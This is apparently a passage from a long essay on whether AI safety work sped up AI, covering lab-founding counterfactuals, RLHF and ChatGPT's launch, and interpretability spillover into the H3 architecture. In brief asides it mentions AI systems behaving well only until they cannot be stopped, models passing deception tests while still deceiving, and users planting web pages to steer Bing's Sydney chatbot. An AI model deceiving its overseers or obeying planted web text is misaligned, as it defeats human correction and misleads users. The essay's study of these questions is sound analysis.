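As an example with invented numbers, suppose two labs started because their founders were worried about AI. If only one had existed, a powerful system would have launched 2 months later than it did. If neither had existed, another company would have launched it 12 months later than it did.

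| Labs that exist | Launch brought forward by |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 months |
| Either one alone | 10 months |
| Both | 12 months |

Each lab can truthfully say that it brought the launch forward by only 2 months, because the other would have caused most of the harm without it. These two effects add up to 4 months, but the labs' joint effect is 12, so neither lab's account includes the other 8.

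The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way of dividing a joint effect so that the shares add up to the total. One adds the participants in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Here, whichever lab comes first contributes 10 months and the other contributes 2, so each lab's share is:

(10 + 2) / 2 = 6 months

This is a sensible way to divide blame but a poor guide to what to do, because no choice makes a difference of 6 months. Closing one lab while the other continues saves 2 months, and preventing both saves 12.

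OpenAI and Anthropic are less symmetrical than this, since Anthropic grew out of OpenAI. If the second lab could not have existed without the first, the first lab's own effect on the same numbers is the full 12 months, because neither lab would exist without it. The second lab's effect is still 2 months. These add up to 14, so two honest accounts can also overstate the total. Under Shapley's method, the second lab now contributes nothing if it comes first in the order, so it gets (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 month and the first lab gets (10 + 12) / 2 = 11.

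### Substitutes from the same movement

The founding histories fit Ngo's point that the "someone else" was often another person worried about AI. Legg had warned about AGI before DeepMind existed, worry about DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI, and people who worried about OpenAI founded Anthropic. Researchers such as Irving also moved between the companies.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, has made a similar claim about the whole effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways of doing good. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, said in a 2021 interview that Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of the movement's concern about AI had been to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI. Berger thought the movement had given this possibility too little attention, though he did not say that Nielsen was right or that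 the effect was clearly bad.

To bring in the value of the labs' safety work, suppose that in the two-lab example each lab's research is worth 3 extra months of preparation to the world:

| Labs that exist | Months lost | Worth of safety work | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one alone | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| Both | 12 | 6 | −6 |

If one lab is certain to exist, starting the second improves the outcome from −7 to −6 months, so each set of founders can be right to go ahead given that the other will. But if neither lab exists, starting one worsens the outcome by 7 months. Founders who cared only about the outcome would therefore stay out if they knew the others would. Both labs exist only because each set of founders expects the other to go ahead.

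What the founders should do therefore depends on whether their own restraint would influence the others. Suppose that both labs will exist if they go ahead, but that if they stay out, there is a chance q that the other founders do too. Then:

gain from going ahead = −6 − (1 − q) × (−7) = 1 − 7q

Going ahead is better only if q is below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. It might well be below that for strangers in competing industries, but these founders knew one another, had read the same arguments and in some cases had worked in the same building. Ngo suggests that people in this field should assume they are choosing for many more people than themselves, partly because others copy them and partly because people who think alike reach similar decisions.

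His advice goes too far if the most important substitute is outside the movement. Suppose that another company would have launched only 3 months later if neither lab had existed. Together, the labs then bring the launch forward by 3 months, while one lab alone brings it forward by 1 month. With the same safety work, one lab has a net effect of +2 months and both together have +3, so founding both was right whatever the founders expected of each other.

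This leaves the factual question of how long companies like Google and Facebook would have taken without any of the worried founders. Google Brain's 100,000 chips suggest a short delay, but DeepMind's lack of interest in language models before Irving arrived suggests a longer one. If Nielsen is right that worry about AI also helped create DeepMind, then DeepMind is one of the movement's own labs, and the outside competition in 2015 was weaker than Altman's email to Musk implied.

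## Human-feedback training and the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, helped make it easy to talk to. Alignment researchers had developed the method to make AI systems do what people want. In *What just happened?*, Ngo ranks the launch among the events that have done most to speed up AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. If ChatGPT depended on RLHF, and RLHF depended on those researchers, then people who wanted alignment to advance faster than capabilities greatly sped up capabilities. They made much less difference if OpenAI could have launched a similar product without RLHF, or if someone else would soon have developed RLHF.

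### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word on web pages, which doesn't teach it to follow instructions. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing exercises instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which did write the story. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

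First, the contractors wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and repeated this for many of the 33,000 prompts in a second set. Ranking nine answers settles 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used the comparisons to train another model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores should fit the contractors' choices as follows:

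probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73 per cent of the time.

Third, the fine-tuned model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the first model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Nobody had to read these answers, so this step could run on a scale that human judges could never match. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training too hard against it produces answers that score well and that people dislike. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

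quantity to maximize = score − β × log(probability of the answer now / its probability after the first step)

The number β sets how strong the penalty is.

Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training bigger ones. They presented this as good news for alignment, but it was also a good commercial reason to use RLHF.

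### Why alignment researchers wanted it

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after ChatGPT appeared. The essay starts from a view he had held since 2015, that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it on those judgements.

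He expected problems with the simple version, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well only until people could no longer stop it. He had ideas for fixing this, such as giving the human judges AI assistants, but few people wanted to work on them. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that learning from expensive human judgements was impractical. He used RLHF to show that it was practical, so that people would take an interest in what might go wrong with it.

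Christiano first planned to use feedback from a program, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that human judgements would be more convincing. The first project trained simple simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the work that became InstructGPT.

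Another OpenAI team, led by John Schulman, built ChatGPT. According to Ngo, it inherited much of its code from WebGPT, a system that could browse the internet. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Schulman had presented WebGPT as an alignment project, arguing roughly that a model that can look things up will be more honest.

Ngo objects that the RLHF papers differ very little from what a far-sighted person trying to maximize capabilities would have written. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence about motives. If making a model do what people want also makes it more useful, someone who cared only about alignment and someone who cared only about sales would both start with RLHF.

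### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

In his post, Christiano argued that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' profits at the time, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and crude fixes could do quite a lot. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but by then companies would have more than enough reason to adopt it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the alignment community's debate, was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that the launch had the same effect as adding about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano called the figure unreasonable, arguing that if every comparable event had such a large effect, the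 total would far exceed the whole variation in AI investment.

Once they compared figures, much of this disagreement disappeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He thought it could vary by about half from year to year, and that successful products explained about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for only 8–20 per cent of this, which he found believable for the biggest AI product in years. Christiano had not realized how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and now accepted the $10 billion:

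10 / 500 = 2 per cent

10 / 200 = 5 per cent

He also corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour. Independent influences on investment partly cancel out, because some push it up while others push it down, so the squares of their typical sizes add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent influences of $10 billion each could account for the variation, since 100 × 10² = 100².

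Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2–5 per cent would bring AGI forward by 1–2 weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a single year. Taking everything into account, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1–4 weeks. He gave no formula, but a simple one produces similar numbers:

weeks sooner = 52 × extra share of investment × years it lasts × returns × weight

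"Returns" is the percentage increase in progress from a 1 per cent increase in money. "Weight" is how much each extra dollar speeds up AGI compared with the average dollar spent on AI.

| Assumptions | Weeks sooner |
|---|---|
| One year, returns of 1, weight of 1 | 1.0–2.6 |
| Same, but returns of 0.4 | 0.4–1.0 |
| Same as the first row, but lasting three years | 3.1–7.8 |
| Same as the first row, but a weight of 3–5 | 3.1–13.0 |

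Christiano's guess of less than a week for a single year fits the second row. It implies that 5 per cent more money buys less than 2 per cent more progress.

Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT would count for 3–5 times as much as other AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. This is the main reason he expected ChatGPT to bring AGI forward by 8–16 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and for the extra money attracting still more.

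He based his multiplier on what he called a random guess that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If he is right and 10 per cent of ordinary AI investment goes to AGI research (an invented figure), an average dollar speeds up AGI as much as 1.9 dollars spent on applications (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1). Then 52 per cent of the ChatGPT money would have to go to AGI research for it to count 3 times as much as ordinary investment, and 94 per cent for it to count 5 times as much. Spending 52 per cent on AGI research is plausible for companies racing each other, but spending 94 per cent would leave almost nothing for products.

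The total is also doubtful. Another commenter calculated that if four big companies had each invested $50 billion in 2023, each would have been paying about 55,000 people to work on AI, out of a workforce of around 100,000–200,000. The commenter thought $50 billion for all four together was more likely. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups and other new organizations gives $150 billion, which raises ChatGPT's share to 6.7 per cent, or about 3.5 weeks on the assumptions in the first row. The launch therefore looks worse if the industry was smaller.

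These estimates are for the whole launch, and only some of the weeks are due to RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would be at least 4–8 of his 8–16 weeks. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained by imitating good conversations would have had a very similar effect, which would mean that almost none of the weeks are due to RLHF. This disagreement therefore matters even more for judging the researchers who developed RLHF than the weight given to each dollar does.

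Christiano later made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is 4.4 days. He thought there was a stronger case against people like him for helping to train language models at all than for working on RLHF.

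Measuring ChatGPT's effect in weeks also leaves out which companies are in the race. Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had drawn in Google and Microsoft, which he thought were less careful than the existing AGI labs and better able to resist regulation. Someone replied that large companies often favour regulation because they can afford its costs more easily than smaller competitors.

### Would imitation have been enough?

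Testing Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well requires comparing a model trained with RLHF to a similar model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Ngo thinks OpenAI published such a comparison. He quotes its announcement that human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. He adds in brackets that the larger model had undergone supervised fine-tuning.

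Ngo seems to have misread a chart. Ouyang and colleagues did train a supervised model with 175 billion parameters, and the chart shows how often each of the other models beat it. But the result Ngo quotes compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues write that these two models differ only in size and in InstructGPT's fine-tuning on human data. The result held when they gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples, but that isn't supervised fine-tuning. The comparison shows that human data can matter more than a hundredfold increase in size, but not how much of the benefit came from imitation and how much from RLHF.

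Another figure from the same paper supports Ngo better. The judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of "our baseline" 73.4 per cent of the time. The baseline appears to be the supervised model with 175 billion parameters, which Ouyang and colleagues call their baseline elsewhere. If so, adding RLHF produced a clear improvement, equivalent to a lead of about one point in the reward model's scores. That is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well".

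But a company without RLHF would have gone beyond 13,000 prompts. It could have paid its contractors to write more and better answers instead of ranking the model's, and nobody has shown how much of the gap that would have closed. The percentage also measures only how often people preferred an answer, not how strongly.

Beth Barnes, another researcher, suggested to Ngo that InstructGPT may have been fitted too closely to the tastes of the people judging it. Ouyang and colleagues partly tested this by hiring new judges who had produced none of the training data. These judges preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original judges did, but the new judges came from the same agencies and may have shared some of the original judges' tastes.

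Christiano relied on a different pair of models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 by RLHF, and released the second just days before ChatGPT. From comparisons he had seen, Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. Someone who used the models most days agreed, and had noticed a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. Another user found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests, but thought ChatGPT was obviously better on the day it came out.

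Comparing 002 with 003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Other participants pointed out that OpenAI may have improved 003 in ways unrelated to RLHF, which would make RLHF look more effective than it was. More importantly, OpenAI had trained 002 on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so 002 had already learned from human feedback and lacked only the reward model and PPO. A modest difference between the two models therefore supports the claim that PPO added little, but it can't show how well a company could have done without asking people to rate a model's answers.

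Habryka found new evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot known as Sydney to its search engine Bing. Sydney soon became notorious for bizarre replies. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, Sydney showed what the next-best method after RLHF could do, and the result was not a viable product. Ngo makes the same argument in 2026.

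Unlike ChatGPT, Sydney could also read search results, and users planted web pages to steer it. One participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that 002 and LaMDA, a Google chatbot from early 2022, did not. Neither of those models had used RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation but offered to bet against it. He predicted that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, it would still fail far worse than ChatGPT.

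One suggestion in the thread reconciles most of this evidence. RLHF may improve a model's good answers only slightly but do much more to prevent bad ones. Average quality would then hardly change between 002 and 003, though the reduction in bad answers would matter a great deal to a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public. If so, Christiano was too dismissive of RLHF's commercial value. But Habryka was wrong to call RLHF the only substantial change since GPT-3, because ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model and a free, convenient chat window.

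### Who else was working on it

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, other people might have developed it. Ouyang and colleagues list similar work, starting in 2016, that used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue, story writing and other tasks. The basic idea therefore didn't depend on a few people at OpenAI. But most of these projects dealt with a single task, and a general assistant is a large step beyond better translations.

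Other researchers tried to make models follow instructions by fine-tuning them on large collections of standard language tasks with instructions attached, as in FLAN and T0, both published in 2021. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these collections, judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models nearly 80 per cent of the time. The collections consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming. Companies that saw this mismatch would have had a reason to ask people what they preferred.

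Habryka replied that hardly any had done so. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, he wrote, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. (He put the interval at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.)

DeepMind's history mostly supports him. Ngo, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic used RLHF there in 2019 to teach characters in virtual worlds to follow instructions, but they belonged to its safety team. Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model team, later led the development of Sparrow, DeepMind's first chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, recalled thinking that RLHF wouldn't work because it seemed too easy. If Hassabis doubted the method even with Irving there to argue for it, DeepMind would probably have been slower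 to try it without Irving.

Christiano's best candidate for a substitute was Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had pioneered PPO. Christiano thought Schulman would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety and might not have worked on RLHF if somebody had convinced him that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

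The outside work makes it very likely that someone would eventually have developed RLHF without the alignment researchers, but it doesn't show that a chatbot as usable as ChatGPT would have existed by 2022. Habryka's test was whether RLHF teams had formed in organizations that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced, and none of the teams named in the exchange clearly passes it.

### Doing something sooner is an effect

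One commenter objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have been neutral, with no benefit or harm. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that this is the main effect work has in most of science and engineering. By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would also be neutral, since somebody else would have done it too.

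His reply can be written as a formula:

net effect = months sooner × (benefit per month − harm per month)

The likelier it is that someone else would soon have done the work, the fewer months there are to count. That brings the net effect closer to zero, but it can't turn a harmful project into a helpful one, because the benefit shrinks along with the harm. (The exception is when the substitute would have done the work differently. Christiano thought it useful to steer people towards RLHF and away from cruder fixes.)

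People have not always applied this consistently. Habryka remembered arguing about RLHF for two years with researchers who said nobody else was likely to do it, which made their work sound important. So he was unimpressed to hear in 2023 that others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to do RLHF sooner or later, and wanted to do it early so that he could move on to the next problem.

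He probably didn't gain much by starting early. He conceded that most of the follow-up work hadn't succeeded with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only with later models. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, to become interesting with models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else meanwhile. Ngo goes further, writing that the next step more or less never came. Anthropic, for instance, handed more and more of the judging to AI systems instead of finding reliable ways for people to check them.

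RLHF had some early benefits. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a given text (21 against 41 per cent of the time), and Christiano thinks RLHF lets researchers create realistic examples of AI misleading the people who judge it. But if the follow-up work had to wait for bigger models, the benefit per month was small during the years when he was ahead of everyone else. His own estimate of the harm, a few days, is also small. In that case, judged by the aim of advancing alignment faster than capabilities, his work looks like a failure or a mild pessimization, unless the early experience made later alignment research much better.

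*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), published by the AI-alignment start-up Conjecture about three weeks after Christiano's post, disputes the claim that others would soon have done the same. One of its three replies is that competition makes an industry adopt every good idea quickly only when many well-informed people are looking. It adds that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier and they faced little commercial pressure. That fits the scarcity of RLHF teams outside the alignment community.

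Another is that AI progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small push now has large consequences later. This is only half right. Suppose capabilities double every 26 weeks and a discovery makes them 2 per cent better today. The time gained is:

26 × log2(1.02) ≈ 0.74 weeks

The push makes every later milestone, including a catastrophic one, arrive only about five days early, even though the absolute gap between the two curves keeps growing. To bring those dates forward by more, the push has to make growth faster, for instance by attracting investors. Habryka's argument about money is therefore more worrying than the shape of the curve.

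Conjecture's third reply is that if every alignment researcher accepted a little acceleration, the total would soon be large, even if each researcher, like each lab's founders, could truthfully say that their own effect was small.

### Would waiting have caused a sharper jump?

Christiano had another reason to think that holding RLHF back would gain little time. Without it, he argued, people would keep underestimating AI systems, and companies would invest less. Eventually they would find out what the systems could do, and progress would be faster and more abrupt than if they had known all along. The unused potential that builds up in the meantime is called an overhang.

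He applied the same reasoning to spending. If training the first transformative AI costs only $1 billion, companies can afford to spend ten times as much very soon afterwards. If it already costs $10 billion, they have less room to speed up. He also expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, so he preferred gradual progress at that stage to extra time beforehand. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. For example, if withholding RLHF gained four weeks and catching up later used three of them, the net gain would be one week.

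ChatGPT's reception suggests that overhangs are real. According to Christiano, it caused such a stir because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and the release of GPT-4 probably would have closed that gap if ChatGPT had not. But ChatGPT, one of the first widely used products of RLHF, also set off a sudden rush of investment, which early progress was supposed to avoid. Christiano could reply that a later rush would have been bigger.

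Ngo starts his reply from the simplest model of progress, in which doing something earlier lets people do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI will increasingly help to develop better AI, which makes an early gain more valuable. An overhang can outweigh this only if some other input is scarce enough to limit later progress. But safety-minded people have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding and even visas for AI researchers, each time assuming that something else would limit progress, a pattern Ngo calls a "bottleneck of the gaps".

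One possible defence of the overhang argument is that the supply of computer chips takes years to expand. Ngo thinks this defence has become very weak, because so much money has gone into hardware. AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also remembers Sam Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have made any overhang larger.

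Several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself very quickly through better software alone. Ngo's last point is that if AI can do this, scarce hardware would not have held progress back, and all the work that people justified as reducing a hardware overhang brought the danger closer. Ngo doesn't expect such rapid improvement himself, so the point counts only against people who accept both that possibility and the overhang argument.

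Conjecture objects that using up an overhang can't be separated from discovering new capabilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew about this. Once it became public, labs began training models to do it, and the models' abilities rose significantly. Conjecture concludes that the technique's obscurity had slowed progress. That seems right, but the quick improvement afterwards is also the kind of catch-up Christiano predicts.

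How much of a delay lasts depends on how quickly people can catch up afterward. A lab can adopt a prompting trick within weeks, so keeping one secret may produce little lasting delay. Chip factories and power stations, however, take years to build. If ChatGPT persuaded investors to start building them a few months early, those months are hard to recover. If investors had started later, the shortage of chips would have limited how sharply AI capabilities could jump. The overhang argument is therefore more convincing for RLHF as a technique than for the investment that ChatGPT prompted.

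## Published interpretability research that helps build stronger AI

Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed RLHF, and the company sold products trained with it. Most safety research is further from a product. If it speeds up AI, it usually does so because someone elsewhere reads a paper and uses an idea from it. This influence is hard to trace, but in one case the people who borrowed the idea described what they took.

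The idea came from interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally. Training adjusts a neural network's millions or billions of numbers until its outputs are good, but nobody can simply read from those numbers how the network produces an answer. Researchers in *mechanistic* interpretability try to reverse engineer the computation in detail. In the Anthropic paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) give safety as their motive, because people who understand why a model behaves as it does may be able to fix its problems more systematically and foresee those of stronger models.

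### How an induction head works

Most language models are transformers, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer to continue a pattern that has already appeared.

Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Okafor" and later "Ada" alone. The earlier head has added to each token some information about the one before it, so "Okafor" includes the information that it follows "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Okafor" and make it a more likely next word. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training.

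Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. They studied 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 tests that disabled attention heads. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

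Later evidence partly supports them. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled every induction head in three models predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. This shows that induction heads matter for such sequences, but not that they explain most in-context learning in ordinary text.

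### What H3 borrowed

A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention. State space models (SSMs) are a cheaper alternative. They keep a running summary of the text, called the state, and update it at every token:

new state = A × old state + B × current token

output = C × new state + D × current token

The model learns the matrices A, B, C and D. It needs only the current state to generate the next token, and doubling the length of the text only slightly more than doubles the training computation. But in 2022, SSMs still predicted language worse than transformers.

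Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason by giving small models two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special token appears partway through a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to produce whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as a 2, c 4, b 3, d 1 and then a letter, and has to give the matching number. Their new design, H3, solved both almost perfectly:

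| Model | Induction head task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (existing SSM) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (existing SSM) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues inferred from the failures of existing SSMs that these models couldn't reliably remember what followed a particular token or compare tokens from different places. H3 combines two SSMs to do both. Suppose it has to remember that "3" goes with "a". The first SSM holds the most recent tokens. When "3" arrives straight after "a", a multiplication passes the "3" to the second SSM, which stores it. When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves the "3". H3 does much the same job as an induction head, but without attention.

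Fu and colleagues took both a test and a reason to trust it from Anthropic. They cite Olsson and colleagues for the claim that the ability to solve variants of these tasks accounts for most in-context learning in transformers. If that is right, a 30-token puzzle can reveal why a model is bad at real language. They credit associative recall instead to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others, and the multiplications to linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation attention requires.

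### What H3 gained

Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The transformer scored 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

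Without attention, H3 reduced the gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4, a large gain that the induction head task helped produce. The H3 hybrid with two attention layers beat the transformer by 1 point, but the Gated State Spaces hybrid already beat it by 0.8, so using H3 instead added only 0.2 points.

This matters because the hybrid was the main design they scaled up. At 2.7 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text dataset, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer, but that speed comes from the running state, which SSMs had before H3. The paper's other contribution, FlashConv, makes SSMs run faster on existing chips and is unrelated to induction heads. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of SSMs, credits H3 with being the first to close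 most of the gap to attention, and describes FlashConv as a direct precursor of later methods for running such models efficiently.

Fu and colleagues might have reached the same design from associative recall alone, without Anthropic's paper. Associative recall would have been a weaker clue, since Gated State Spaces got 78 per cent right on that task but barely beat guessing on the induction head task. The paper therefore most likely brought H3 forward by some unknown time. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, adds that a later architecture, Hyena, also drew on the induction-heads paper. One researcher replied that they knew of other capabilities papers that credited interpretability, but of none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models by then. H3 is good evidence that interpretability research spills over into capabilities, but it gives little reason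 to think this has brought powerful AI much closer.

### Whether to publish

H3 helped start a debate in 2023, when alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether publishing mechanistic interpretability research could advance capabilities faster than alignment. They wrote that two recent capabilities papers had cited the induction-heads work as a core motivation, and that the papers' authors had confirmed this.

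Hobbhahn and Chan thought the usual arguments for publishing interpretability research were strong. Alignment is probably too hard for a few small groups to solve alone, and outsiders can't build on or criticize work they never see. Publication also helps newcomers find jobs and funding. But an insight might improve a model directly, inspire a new design, or give developers tools to test changes faster. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable, and they thought most advances had come from broad ideas and trial and error.

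They did not find this record very reassuring, because interpretability might have done little for capabilities only because it was not yet good at much. Better tools would probably help both safety and capabilities. They also expected a few discoveries to account for most of the benefit and harm, so a run of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. If 1 foundational paper in 20 did serious harm, five in a row would still be harmless 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵).

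Another danger is that if researchers publish a test for deception, developers may train their models until they pass it, and the models might still deceive people in ways the test doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore wanted to keep some tests in reserve.

They concluded that no single rule fits all interpretability research. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely, but first showing work with high potential to advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people. A fundamental insight into how networks learn needs more caution than a method for detecting something inside a model, and another example of a known kind of circuit needs very little. When in doubt, a researcher should be cautious, because nobody can withdraw an idea once others have copied it.

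The people they consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the induction-heads paper, thought that trying to track every indirect effect would paralyse the field. He saw more value in choosing good projects than in hiding bad ones, because a researcher whose result would be harmful to publish should probably have worked on something else. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ideally have a large community share its findings internally and keep them from everyone else. A commenter who also favoured secrecy admitted having no good way to include independent researchers and small organisations. Excluding them is a serious drawback if they are the people most likely to find something the large groups have missed.

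In the discussion of H3, one participant argued that capabilities researchers will use most general discoveries first, because their work is easier and there are more of them. Another replied that alignment could still gain more from the same discovery, since one more way to improve capabilities may add little if many already exist, whereas a single workable method could be invaluable for alignment. The reply is sound, but it applies only to discoveries that give alignment researchers such a method. The first participant advised studying models' values rather than their general workings, which should make the results harder to use for other purposes.

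Some interpretability researchers want their work to improve models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page from Stanford, credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements and urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. A paper like H3 is a success for someone with that goal, and could count as pessimization only for someone who had set out to keep capabilities from getting ahead.

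### Why spillover is hard to measure

Nobody appears to have measured how much capabilities research across the field depends on safety research. Counting citations wouldn't measure this reliably, because a citation shows only that the authors knew of a paper, not whether they needed it or added it afterwards to explain a choice they had already made. The H3 paper is unusual in saying what its authors used, but its references don't show how soon they would have found the same design without Anthropic's research.

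Companies also use ideas without publishing anything. If an engineer reads about induction heads and changes an unreleased model, there may be no citation. An estimate based on papers could be too low because the most valuable uses are secret, or too high because many citations are unimportant.

For each use that somebody does find, the time gained is roughly:

months gained = chance the work was needed × months to find a substitute × share of AI progress affected

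Suppose the chance is 10 to 50 per cent, finding a substitute would take 2 to 10 months, and the use affects 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of progress. These ranges are invented and fairly narrow for such questions. Even so, the safety paper brings powerful AI forward by about 9 minutes if all three figures are at their lowest, and by about 18 hours if all three are at their highest. A hundred similar uses whose effects add up would bring it forward by between 15 hours and two and a half months.

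To judge whether the research made things worse, one has to estimate both how much it helped build stronger AI and how much it improved safety. The second estimate is at least as uncertain as the first. Some of the safety benefit may come years later, when researchers use an old method on a new danger.

### More safety than capabilities

Researchers often defend work that advances both alignment and capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more. But the two kinds of progress have no common unit. The estimates for RLHF were in weeks of acceleration, and nobody had estimated its benefit to alignment in the same unit. One commenter on this argument observed that such vague quantities can support any conclusion, and that people will want to reach the one that favours their own work.

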